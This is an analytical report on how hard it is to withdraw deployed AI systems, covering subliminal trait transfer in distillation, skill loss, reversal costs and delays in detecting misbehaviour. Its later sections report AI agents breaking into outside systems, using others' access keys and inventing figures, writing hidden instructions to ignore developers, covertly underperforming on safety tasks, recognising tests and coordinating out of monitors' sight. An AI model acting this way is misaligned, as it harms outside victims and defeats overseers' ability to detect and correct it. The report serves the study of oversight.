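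Supporters also say that criminals will obtain open models whatever the law says. This is a good argument for publishing a model no better than those already in circulation, but a poor one for publishing the first open model at a new level of ability, because that release gives everyone, including criminals, the new ability sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, the danger of an AI takeover from open models would be limited if companies could align their own systems, since closed models are about six months ahead, but such a lead helps less against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

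A company can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, but if it withholds them, it can still publish them later. This favours testing for dangerous abilities before publication, but doesn't justify withholding a model that only reads addresses on parcels.

### Code and data the model has already produced

A model's output can be harder to trace than its weights because it often doesn't show which model produced it. Programs keep running after the model that wrote them is withdrawn, and models now write much of the code at some AI companies. If a model tended to leave the same weakness in login pages, the sites' owners would need to know which pages it wrote. Without records, engineers would have to inspect every login page, perhaps without the tool they had relied on to read the code.

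A model's output can spread further than the model itself, because people pass it on without saying where it came from. Suppose a model sorts 500,000 patient notes for a hospital and wrongly marks 2% of them as low priority. (These figures are invented.) If the hospital withdraws the model, 10,000 wrong labels remain, some of which it has already sent to insurers and researchers. The hospital can pay staff to check its own notes, but it can't make the recipients replace their copies, and some patients will already have waited too long.

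### Traits that pass to later models

Developers often train a new model on an older one's output. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that if the teacher is misaligned, deleting everything objectionable from its output before training may not prevent the student from becoming misaligned too.

EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, a preference for owls and had it generate lists of random numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists, which contained no reference to owls, and asked for its favourite animal. Its answer was the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the lists came from a model with no favourite animal. Preferences for other animals and for trees were passed on in the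 same way. Models trained on lists from misaligned models produced answers encouraging crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. They traced it mathematically to the common starting point of teacher and student. In simplified form, let both begin with the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. When the teacher writes numbers, this change shifts its outputs by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. Training adjusts the student's weights to reproduce that shift. For one small step of size η, with squared error as the measure of failure, the adjustment is η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Its overlap with the teacher's own change is

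Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about. Each weight affects many outputs, so a change learned from numbers can also alter an answer about animals. If the student began with different weights, its *J* would differ from the teacher's and the result would no longer be a square. The formula covers only overall movement in one small step, so it doesn't predict whether a particular trait will pass to the student.

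Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly between models with the same origin. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. For example, Qwen students of an OLMo teacher that favoured dogs chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training.

Newer work suggests a shared origin makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students from small models, most with about 160 million weights. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. With identical models, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in different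 orders, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points, although one student gained 61.1 points.

Part of the signal was how often the teacher model produced each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in their smallest models.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights without changing the originals. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction that precedes a user's question. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when this instruction matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% when they removed it. The original model mentioned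 wolves in 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect when training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

A preference for owls is harmless and simple, and Cloud and colleagues named that simplicity as a limitation of their work. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex traits between models with the same origin. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated requests. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. A third student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original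 model.

No student matched its teacher, and the results varied with the set-up. For the French and chess results, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next words or digits. A developer has those probabilities for its own models, but an outsider who copies only the text doesn't.

Developers may be able to block some transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds subliminal learning in all eight new tasks tested, and presents a method that detects and prevents it without harming performance on the task. The test of this method used animal preferences in one fairly small model, so it is unclear whether the method would catch a subtler fault.

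A developer that withdraws a model therefore needs to know which later models learned from it, and can't rule out inherited traits just by reading their training data. Models that share its origin deserve the closest checks, including altered copies of the same open model, which all began with the same weights. But in these experiments, researchers planted the traits and knew what to look for. They did not trace an accidental fault from one commercial product into the next.

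### Changes in other people's systems

An agent can send messages, spend money, open accounts and alter software. In several incidents in 2026, agents broke into systems outside the companies running them. Withdrawing an agent prevents new actions but does not undo earlier ones. An engineer with good logs can restore a changed setting, but no one can reverse the disclosure of a secret that a competitor has already read.

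Changes an agent makes to systems owned by others are the hardest to undo. The agent's developer may have no right to inspect the affected system, and its owner may not know that anything has changed. The agent might have left software running there, or sent its own weights to a computer that nobody is watching, in which case the developer would also have the problem of stolen weights.

### A test for the week after withdrawal

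Before approving a deployment, the people in charge can imagine withdrawing the system and ask three questions about the following week. What would still exist? Who would hold it? Could anyone find all of it? The directors of the electricity operator in the earlier hypothetical case might have written down these answers:

| What would still exist | Who would hold it | Could the operator find it? |
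|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The company that built it | Yes, unless someone has stolen a copy |
| Control software the system wrote | The operator | Yes, if its records show who wrote each change |
| Demand forecasts | The operator, the regulator and neighbouring grids | Only the copies it recorded sending |
| A newer model trained on the system's decisions | The company that built it | Only if that company kept training records and shares them |
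| Long contracts with the favoured suppliers | The suppliers | Yes, but it can't cancel them alone |

If nobody can say who would hold something, the directors should treat that part of the deployment as irreversible. Before deployment, they can make some parts easier to undo by recording who receives each forecast or by limiting the length of any contract the system may sign.

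## How dependence makes switching off too costly

Even if a company could find and remove everything an AI system had left behind, it might not be able to work without the system. The reversal cost is the money, time and harm that withdrawing a system at a given moment would involve. At the hypothetical electricity operator, this cost was small while the old dispatchers still worked in the control room, and it grew as they left. As the reversal cost rises, people may keep the right to decide but lose every practical replacement for the system.

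### Staff who leave and skills that fade

A grid operator that dismisses a dispatcher can at first hire a replacement from a neighbouring grid. If those grids also automate, training courses close and experienced dispatchers retire. The operator would then have to train beginners with hardly anyone left to teach them, so the last ten dispatchers it dismissed would cost far more to replace than the first ten.

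Companies spend much less if they reverse an AI deployment early. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 redundancies announced after it introduced an AI system to answer calls. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. It began recruiting people for this work again in 2025, after its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered. Plenty of people can still answer customers' questions, so these cases are weak evidence of how easily companies could reverse the automation of work that takes years to learn.

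People who keep their jobs may also lose skills they no longer use. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

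The researchers looked only at examinations done without the tool, comparing roughly the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6–10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

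The fall may have other causes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of examinations, with and without the tool, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The centres may also have reorganised their work in ways that the study didn't measure. Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. If so, reversal would probably be much faster, because changing a habit back takes less time than relearning a skill.

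*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, this last rate didn't differ significantly from the first.

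Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval ran from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher. This is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the 31% estimated in Poland. The comparison is rough, because the two teams counted different growths and the Norwegian interval is not adjusted for differences between patients.

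*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. In a letter responding to that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading. Doctors who can rely on the tool to spot growths may put more effort into other parts of the examination, such as inspecting hidden folds of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills they would need if the tool failed. In reply, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating".

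Their reply also raises a problem for measuring reversal costs. If doctors get worse at working without the tool, comparing examinations with and without it makes the tool look more valuable, even if it finds no more growths than before. A hospital might take this as a reason to rely on the tool more, although part of the measured benefit is damage the tool has done. Comparing today's results with those from before the tool arrived would help separate that damage from the real benefit.

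### A model in which lost skill returns slowly

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of skill loss. It tracks human skill *H*, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and *D*, the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the top equation, α sets how fast people learn and β sets how fast they forget. Learning requires practice, so it stops when people delegate everything (*D* = 1). It also requires some existing skill. The small number ε is what people could still learn without any existing skill, for example through schools and manuals. The other equation describes adoption. People delegate more when the AI's ability *K* exceeds their own, at a rate set by γ. They also delegate more when others around them do, where *D̄* is the average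 share delegated and δ is the strength of social pressure.

Park and colleagues' standard values are α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01. In their equation, people who delegate everything lose half of their skill in (ln 2)/0.03, or about 23 units of time. If they lose all of it and then stop using AI, they take about 92 units to regain half, four times as long. Recovery starts slowly, at αε = 0.0005 per unit, because beginners have almost no skill to build on.

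The paper's supplement gives 2,000 units for the same recovery, and the paper claims that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation. The 2,000 figure is 1/(αε), which ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns. The main text gives 78 units, which matches the equation if recovery starts from 1% of full skill. If one unit is a month, ten years of complete delegation would leave people with less than 3% of their skill, and they would need five to six years to get back to half. That is far less than centuries, but still too long for the operator's customers to wait for electricity.

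The model also has a threshold. Among 100 simulated people, average skill stayed above 0.8 as long as *K* was below 0.8, but fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and to 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. Near that threshold, a small improvement in the AI could cause a large loss of human skill. From scores on knowledge, coding, medical and legal tests, the authors estimate *K* at 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025, though they treat these as upper bounds because tests can overstate competence in real work. If the threshold exists and the estimates are roughly right, researchers should soon find large losses of skill among programmers, doctors and lawyers.

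All this follows from the equations, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. They estimated the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single measured decline, one of which is the Polish result, but anyone can match one measurement by adjusting one rate. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet use as a proxy for delegation, but much else changed in those schools between 2003 and 2022.

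The assumption that skill depends on practice has better support. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower in later exams without it, while students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline. So the way a company deploys a system can affect how quickly it becomes harder to switch off. Park and colleagues also tested the idea that people will put the time they save into other skills. In a two-skill version of their model, overall ability rose slightly when AI could do only one of the tasks, but both skills collapsed when it could do both.

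### Rebuilt work and a single supplier

Rehiring skilled people may not be enough if the work has changed. Suppose the electricity operator comes to trust its AI system and connects thousands of home batteries that need new instructions every few seconds. Even sixty fully skilled dispatchers couldn't send those instructions by hand. To withdraw the system, the operator would have to disconnect the batteries and replace them with power stations that it may have closed years ago.

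Replacing one AI system with another is usually cheaper than returning the work to people, but it requires another supplier and time to adapt. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises business customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models. The minimum for specialised versions is three months. The notice lets customers test a successor and adjust their software, which takes time even when the successor also comes from OpenAI.

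OpenAI allows itself to act faster when safety or compliance requires it. This is sensible, but customers may get the least time to adapt when a fault is most dangerous. A customer with contracts at two suppliers is better protected, unless both suppliers' systems use the same underlying model and the fault is in that model.

### Money that depends on the system

An owner usually puts the savings from a new system to use. The electricity operator might cut its prices, borrow against higher expected profits and sell shares to a pension fund. If it then withdrew the system, households would pay more, lenders might lose money and pensions would shrink. None of these people chose the system, and most may not know it exists, but all would have a reason to oppose its withdrawal.

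A government can ease the financial losses from switching a system off by compensating a pension fund, for example, or spreading a loss over many years. But if nobody knows how to balance the grid, no payment will restore that skill in time to prevent blackouts next week. An estimate of the losses from reversal should therefore list those that money could cover separately from those that only time could repair.

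### Users who object

Customers can also become attached to a system. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 because paying customers protested. According to OpenAI (2026), some of them had said they needed more time to move their work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work or similar practical purposes, and about 27% expressed a personal attachment such as companionship. These figures include the 6.3% that expressed both, so roughly a third of posts showed at least one kind of dependence. One user called the loss of the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Paying customers in particular objected to losing the right to choose their own tools.

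*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorted about 57,000 posts by theme, found that users also discussed how much notice they got, how fast OpenAI retired the model and whether the replacement was ready. Both collections cover only people who cared enough to post, so they can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI tried again the next year, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure counts people on the free version, who had no access to GPT-4o, the share among paying customers was higher. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI gave business, enterprise and education customers until 3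 April to move the custom assistants they had built on it. The January announcement left API access unchanged, so companies whose own software relied on the model weren't cut off in February.

Withdrawing GPT-4o had therefore become less disruptive in about six months, because most people had moved to newer models and the rest had some warning. For later retirements, OpenAI's *Model release notes* set periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. But OpenAI was retiring a little-used product with a successor ready. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in its most popular model would have neither advantage.

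The case also shows why adoption figures are a poor measure of dependence. The electricity operator can't stop using its system, yet it counts as one adopter, the same as a firm whose staff use a chatbot to polish emails and could stop tomorrow. To measure dependence, a survey would have to ask how long each firm could carry on without its system and what that would cost.

### Rivals who keep theirs

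The cost to a company of withdrawing a system also depends on what its competitors do. Suppose two insurers use AI to settle claims, and going back to human staff would cost each of them £10 million in hiring and training (the figures are invented). If only one goes back, it also loses £30 million because customers leave for its cheaper rival. If each would pay up to £20 million to be rid of a fault that both systems share, neither will withdraw its system alone for £40 million, but both would be willing to do so together for £10 million each.

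The same pressure that pushes firms to automate in Critch's production web also stops them from going back. If a regulator orders both insurers to withdraw their systems on the same day, it removes three-quarters of the cost to each, even if neither has trained any more claims handlers. But it can't give that order to a foreign rival outside its jurisdiction, and armed forces have no regulator above them.

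### How long the way back stays affordable

The reversal window is the time from deployment until the reversal cost exceeds what those in charge would pay. Suppose that the cost starts at *C* and doubles every *T* months. After *t* months it is

*C* × 2^(*t*/*T*).

If those in charge would pay at most *P*, the window closes when this expression equals *P*. Dividing both sides by *C* and taking the logarithm to base 2, which counts doublings, gives

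*t* = *T* × log₂(*P*/*C*).

Suppose withdrawing an AI system would cost £1 million at first, and the directors would be willing to pay up to £64 million. The cost reaches that limit after six doublings, so they have 24 months to withdraw the system if the cost doubles every four months, and 12 months if it doubles every two.

Being willing to pay more to switch the system off adds little time. Directors who would pay £128 million instead of £64 million gain one more doubling, which extends the 24 months to 28. If they instead slow the growth so that the cost doubles every eight months, they have 48 months. Keeping some trained staff, or avoiding a contract that ties the company to one supplier, may therefore help more than a promise to act firmly later.

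The amount *P* also depends on what is wrong. The same directors might pay £64 million to stop a system that endangers lives, but only £2 million to stop one that makes electricity slightly more expensive. If the cost of switching off doubles every four months, they have only four months to stop the system with the pricing fault. That time includes any delay in noticing the fault, so a pricing fault that stays hidden for five months would already be too expensive to correct.

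What people are willing to pay can change as well. If *P* itself doubles every *S* months, perhaps because the company is growing or the harm is becoming clearer, the window becomes

*t* = log₂(*P*/*C*) / (1/*T* − 1/*S*).

With *T* = 4 and *S* = 8, the original 24 months become 48. If *P* grows at least as fast as the reversal cost, the window never closes. So a company that grows richer through automation might still be able to pay for the reversal, if money can buy what it needs.

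### When the cost does not keep doubling

Constant doubling is an assumption, and none of the evidence on colonoscopy or GPT-4o measures a doubling time. It is plausible while each step makes the next one easier, for example when firms dismiss staff because other firms have done so and training courses then close. It can't last forever, because the operator can dismiss each of its sixty dispatchers only once. With a starting cost of 1 and a limit of 64, other patterns give very different windows:

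| How the reversal cost changes | Invented example | Reversal window |
|---|---|---|
| It doubles at a steady pace | Doubles every 4 months | 24 months |
| It rises by equal amounts | Rises by 0.25 a month | 252 months, or 21 years |
| It levels off | Never exceeds 40 | Never closes |
| It jumps | Goes from 5 to 100 when the old control room closes in month 10 | 10 months |
| It falls | Users move to a successor | Never closes, if they move before the cost reaches 64 |

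The doubling cost and the steadily rising one both start at 1 and reach 2 after four months. Someone who measured only then couldn't tell whether the window for withdrawal was two years or twenty-one. By month 12 the costs would be 8 and 4, so an owner who repeats the estimate during the first year can tell them apart while the cost of withdrawal is still low. The owner should also look for single decisions that would make the cost jump, such as closing a control room or a training school, because a smooth curve fitted to past costs would not predict those jumps.

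### Technologies that societies did give up

Societies have given up widespread technologies before, which is some reassurance. Britain opened its first public coal-fired power station in 1882 and still got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012, yet it closed its last coal plant in September 2024. Cars around the world once ran on leaded petrol, but by 2021 no country sold it for cars. Governments have also phased out most ozone-depleting chemicals. Projecting forward from the growth of dependence on coal or lead would have wrongly suggested that neither could ever be abandoned.

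These withdrawals were affordable because a substitute could do the same job. Gas plants and wind farms supplied the same grid as coal plants, and drivers could buy unleaded petrol at the same stations. Owners had years to replace old equipment, much of which was due to wear out anyway. National rules applied to every seller, so a refinery that stopped adding lead didn't lose customers to one that carried on. Withdrawal became cheaper because people invested in alternatives before the deadline.

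But none of these societies went back to an earlier way of working. Britain, for example, replaced coal with other sources of electricity. The precedents therefore give reason to hope that people could replace a faulty AI system with a sound one, even after coming to depend on it. They are less helpful if no sound system is available or if the replacement has the same fault. People would then have to do the work themselves, and those who know how may have retired.

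## How long misbehaviour goes unnoticed

Any delay in noticing a fault uses up part of the reversal window. The recognition lag is the time from the start of a fault until the people able to act know about it and believe it. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers, and the published dates of these incidents give some idea of how long this lag can be.

### From the fault to someone who can act

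A fault first has to leave a trace, such as an entry in a computer's log of what it has done. Then someone has to see the trace, understand it and tell whoever can act on it. Each step can cause a delay, and fixing one delay may not shorten the others. For example, better logs don't help if nobody reads them.

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later released. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.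 That was 84 days after the break-in, counting from the American date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*.

The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they read it almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness in the website on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. The recognition lag was therefore about eight weeks for OpenAI, twelve for Services Australia and thirteen for the prime minister's office. OpenAI could restrain its agents after eight weeks, but only the Australian government could close the website, and it didn't yet know it had a reason to. Officials rated the impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

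Sometimes one organisation detects an AI's misbehaviour while another has the information needed to explain it. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face detected and investigated the attack with the help of its own AI, according to Scientific American, but didn't know which model was behind it. It announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports, and traced the attack to its agents the next day. By then, according to sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it.

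The extent of the attack became public in stages. On 28 July, a security executive confirmed to Axios that the agents had also broken into the assets of a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). According to MyJoyOnline, OpenAI later admitted that the agents had used logins found online to enter four other services. A company that stopped investigating once it had identified the culprit would have missed some of the victims.

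### When the incidents of 2026 came to light

Four incidents at OpenAI have dates for their start, discovery and disclosure. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the dates of two that OpenAI reported on 16 September. In one, a model looking for revenue data used other people's access keys, then invented the figures it couldn't find. In the other, an unreleased model wrote instructions unrelated to its task into its own working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages.

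| Incident | Began | OpenAI noticed | OpenAI told outsiders | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of other people's access keys | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September | 10 | 114 |
| Medicare website | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 55 | At least 29 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | 8 | 2 |
| Instructions in working summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September | 22 | 38 |

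The delay before discovery and the delay after it have different causes. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay in the Medicare case to "validating and investigating the facts". The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes a statement in which OpenAI admitted more generally that it had often waited until it could collect several cases of misbehaviour in one report. Better monitoring wouldn't have shortened that wait. The quick disclosure in July came after the victim had already made the attack public.

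OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, set out a faster process. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. They include incidents that affect other organisations, which are the ones outsiders most need to hear about. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case.

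Other developers have also taken months to disclose incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, and in September Google confirmed an incident from May. These dates give the total delay, but not how much of it passed before the developers discovered the incidents. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* also names Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI as late reporters. It describes an OpenAI model that uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI disclosed the incident eleven months later.

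Disclosure may have become faster since then. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. One case does not establish a trend, and this one involved no outside victim who had to be told.

The dates also depend on what counts as the fault. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's agents had been working together for months before that. If the fault was the unauthorised cooperation, it went unnoticed for several months, and the table's eight days cover only the end of that period. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

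### Why the true lag is probably longer

The table contains only faults that somebody found. Suppose 100 faults begin on the same day, and half take one month to find and half take two years. A year later, a table of known faults would have 50 entries and an average lag of one month, although the true average is 12.5 months. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it is worst when the faults are recent, as they are here.

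OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review of past activity that it began only after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without that attack, the break-in might still be unknown. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and Inc. Russia reports that the court papers mention at least 80 incidents, most of them not previously public. These are allegations, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. Even so, the four rows in the table above are clearly a small selection.

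Break-ins are the kind of fault that people find most easily, because they start at a particular moment, leave entries in a log and have a victim with a reason to complain. A system that slowly changes how a bank lends, how a company hires or what a ministry's advisers recommend may have none of these features. Each decision looks defensible, and the person it affects sees only that one.

Suppose a bank's system should approve 60% of applicants from a certain district but now approves 58% (again, the figures are invented). Chance alone makes the approval rate vary from month to month. If *p* is the expected rate and *n* the number of applications, the typical size of this variation is

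√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the shift of two percentage points to be twice as large as the typical variation, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, the bank needs

*n* = 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.02² = 2,400 applications.

With 200 applications a month from that district, this takes a year, and even then the shift has only about an even chance of crossing the threshold. A shift of one percentage point would take four years to detect. The calculation assumes that someone is already watching this district and knows what the approval rate should be. If the rate drifts down gradually, or the local economy changes at the same time, detection takes longer.

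### What could lengthen it

Faults can become harder to find while measures of safety improve. Christiano described systems that raise a measure while the real goal suffers, and this can happen with safety too. Developers usually respond to a fault by training the system against it and checking that it becomes rarer. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* imagines a company where worrying incidents fall steeply as its AI gets more powerful. Its managers take this as proof of safety, but the systems may have learned to avoid getting caught. The essay compares these systems to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he hid his drug use so well.

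A fall in detected misbehaviour is hard to interpret. During training, OpenAI's monitors found that 2.15% of the working summaries they checked from GPT-5.6 Sol contained instructions the model had written to itself to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour. The rate for the newer GPT-6 Astra was 0.27%. Astra may do this less often, but the rate would also fall if the monitors missed more of the behaviour.

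thezvi discusses one reason for doubt, a different problem with Astra, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI gave the model matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the others. In most of the sessions where researchers had first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors raised no alarm.

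Marcus Williams, a researcher quoted in the article, had no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model judged the tasks dubious but avoided refusing openly. Either way, the incident weakens a method developers rely on heavily, in which other systems read the reasoning that current models write out as they work and look for signs of trouble. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, cites experiments in which monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of agents pursuing a hidden side task, depending on what the monitors could see, including whether they could read the reasoning. If that reasoning reveals less about a model's decisions, detection rates will probably fall towards the lower end of the range.

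Tests before deployment have a related weakness, because a model may recognise them. In December 2026, OpenAI warned that more capable models detect signs of an artificial test and adjust their behaviour to the developers' apparent expectations, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). Every test would then miss a fault that appears only in real use, and the delay in noticing it would start on the day of deployment, with nobody looking for it.

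Some tests make models look worse than they are in more realistic conditions. OpenAI also found that models which reasoned more about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. EleutherAI reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini models sabotaged about 2–3% of simulated programming and research tasks, but only a fraction of a percent when the scenarios were more natural. So test scores can be too favourable or too harsh, and a company can't correct for the error without observing the system at work.

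Agents are harder to observe when they work for hours or days. OpenAI has concluded that checking each action separately is no longer enough for such agents, because a series of permitted actions can lead to a result nobody would have permitted. Someone has to follow the whole course of the work, which takes longer.

Companies often have one AI system check another, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models in which pairs of models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four possible answers, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted across providers.

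Suppose three AI systems review a loan decision and each misses a fault 10% of the time. All three will miss it in one case in a thousand if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if they share the same blind spot. When they all miss it, the bank's managers see three reviewers in full agreement. Three human reviewers with the same training could also share a blind spot, but the bank could more easily find a fourth with different training.

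### What could shorten it

Detailed logs let people find a fault long after it happened. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered billions of past runs, and the Medicare break-in was still in the records two months later. On the day of the break-in, the agent got round repeated refusals from the website. If OpenAI had been checking for that pattern as the agent worked, it might have learned of the problem that morning. Fortune reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running without the same safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products, because the company was still testing them.

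Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automatic monitors that follow an agent as it works and either stop it or call a person when something looks wrong. These monitors matter most where the stakes are high, where nobody can undo the action and where the agent has many tools to choose from. They can also cost about as much as the agents they watch, and too many alarms are as bad as too few. If a company runs a million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, its staff must check a thousand false alarms every day.

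People have to tell these monitors roughly what to look for. OpenAI has also tried a more open-ended search, in which AI judges go through past conversations to find places where the user's mood worsened, then assess whether the model caused it. This might reveal a slow drift that triggers no alarm. But it depends on users noticing that something is wrong and showing it, so it wouldn't help the bank's rejected applicants, who may never talk to the system.

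People outside OpenAI have found faults that the company had not disclosed. According to Fortune (2026), researchers reported in September that AI agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors from web addresses linked to OpenAI came to the site, so the researchers inferred that the company had probably found out and shut the agents down. If they were right, OpenAI already knew about the activity, and the report helped only people outside the company learn of it sooner.

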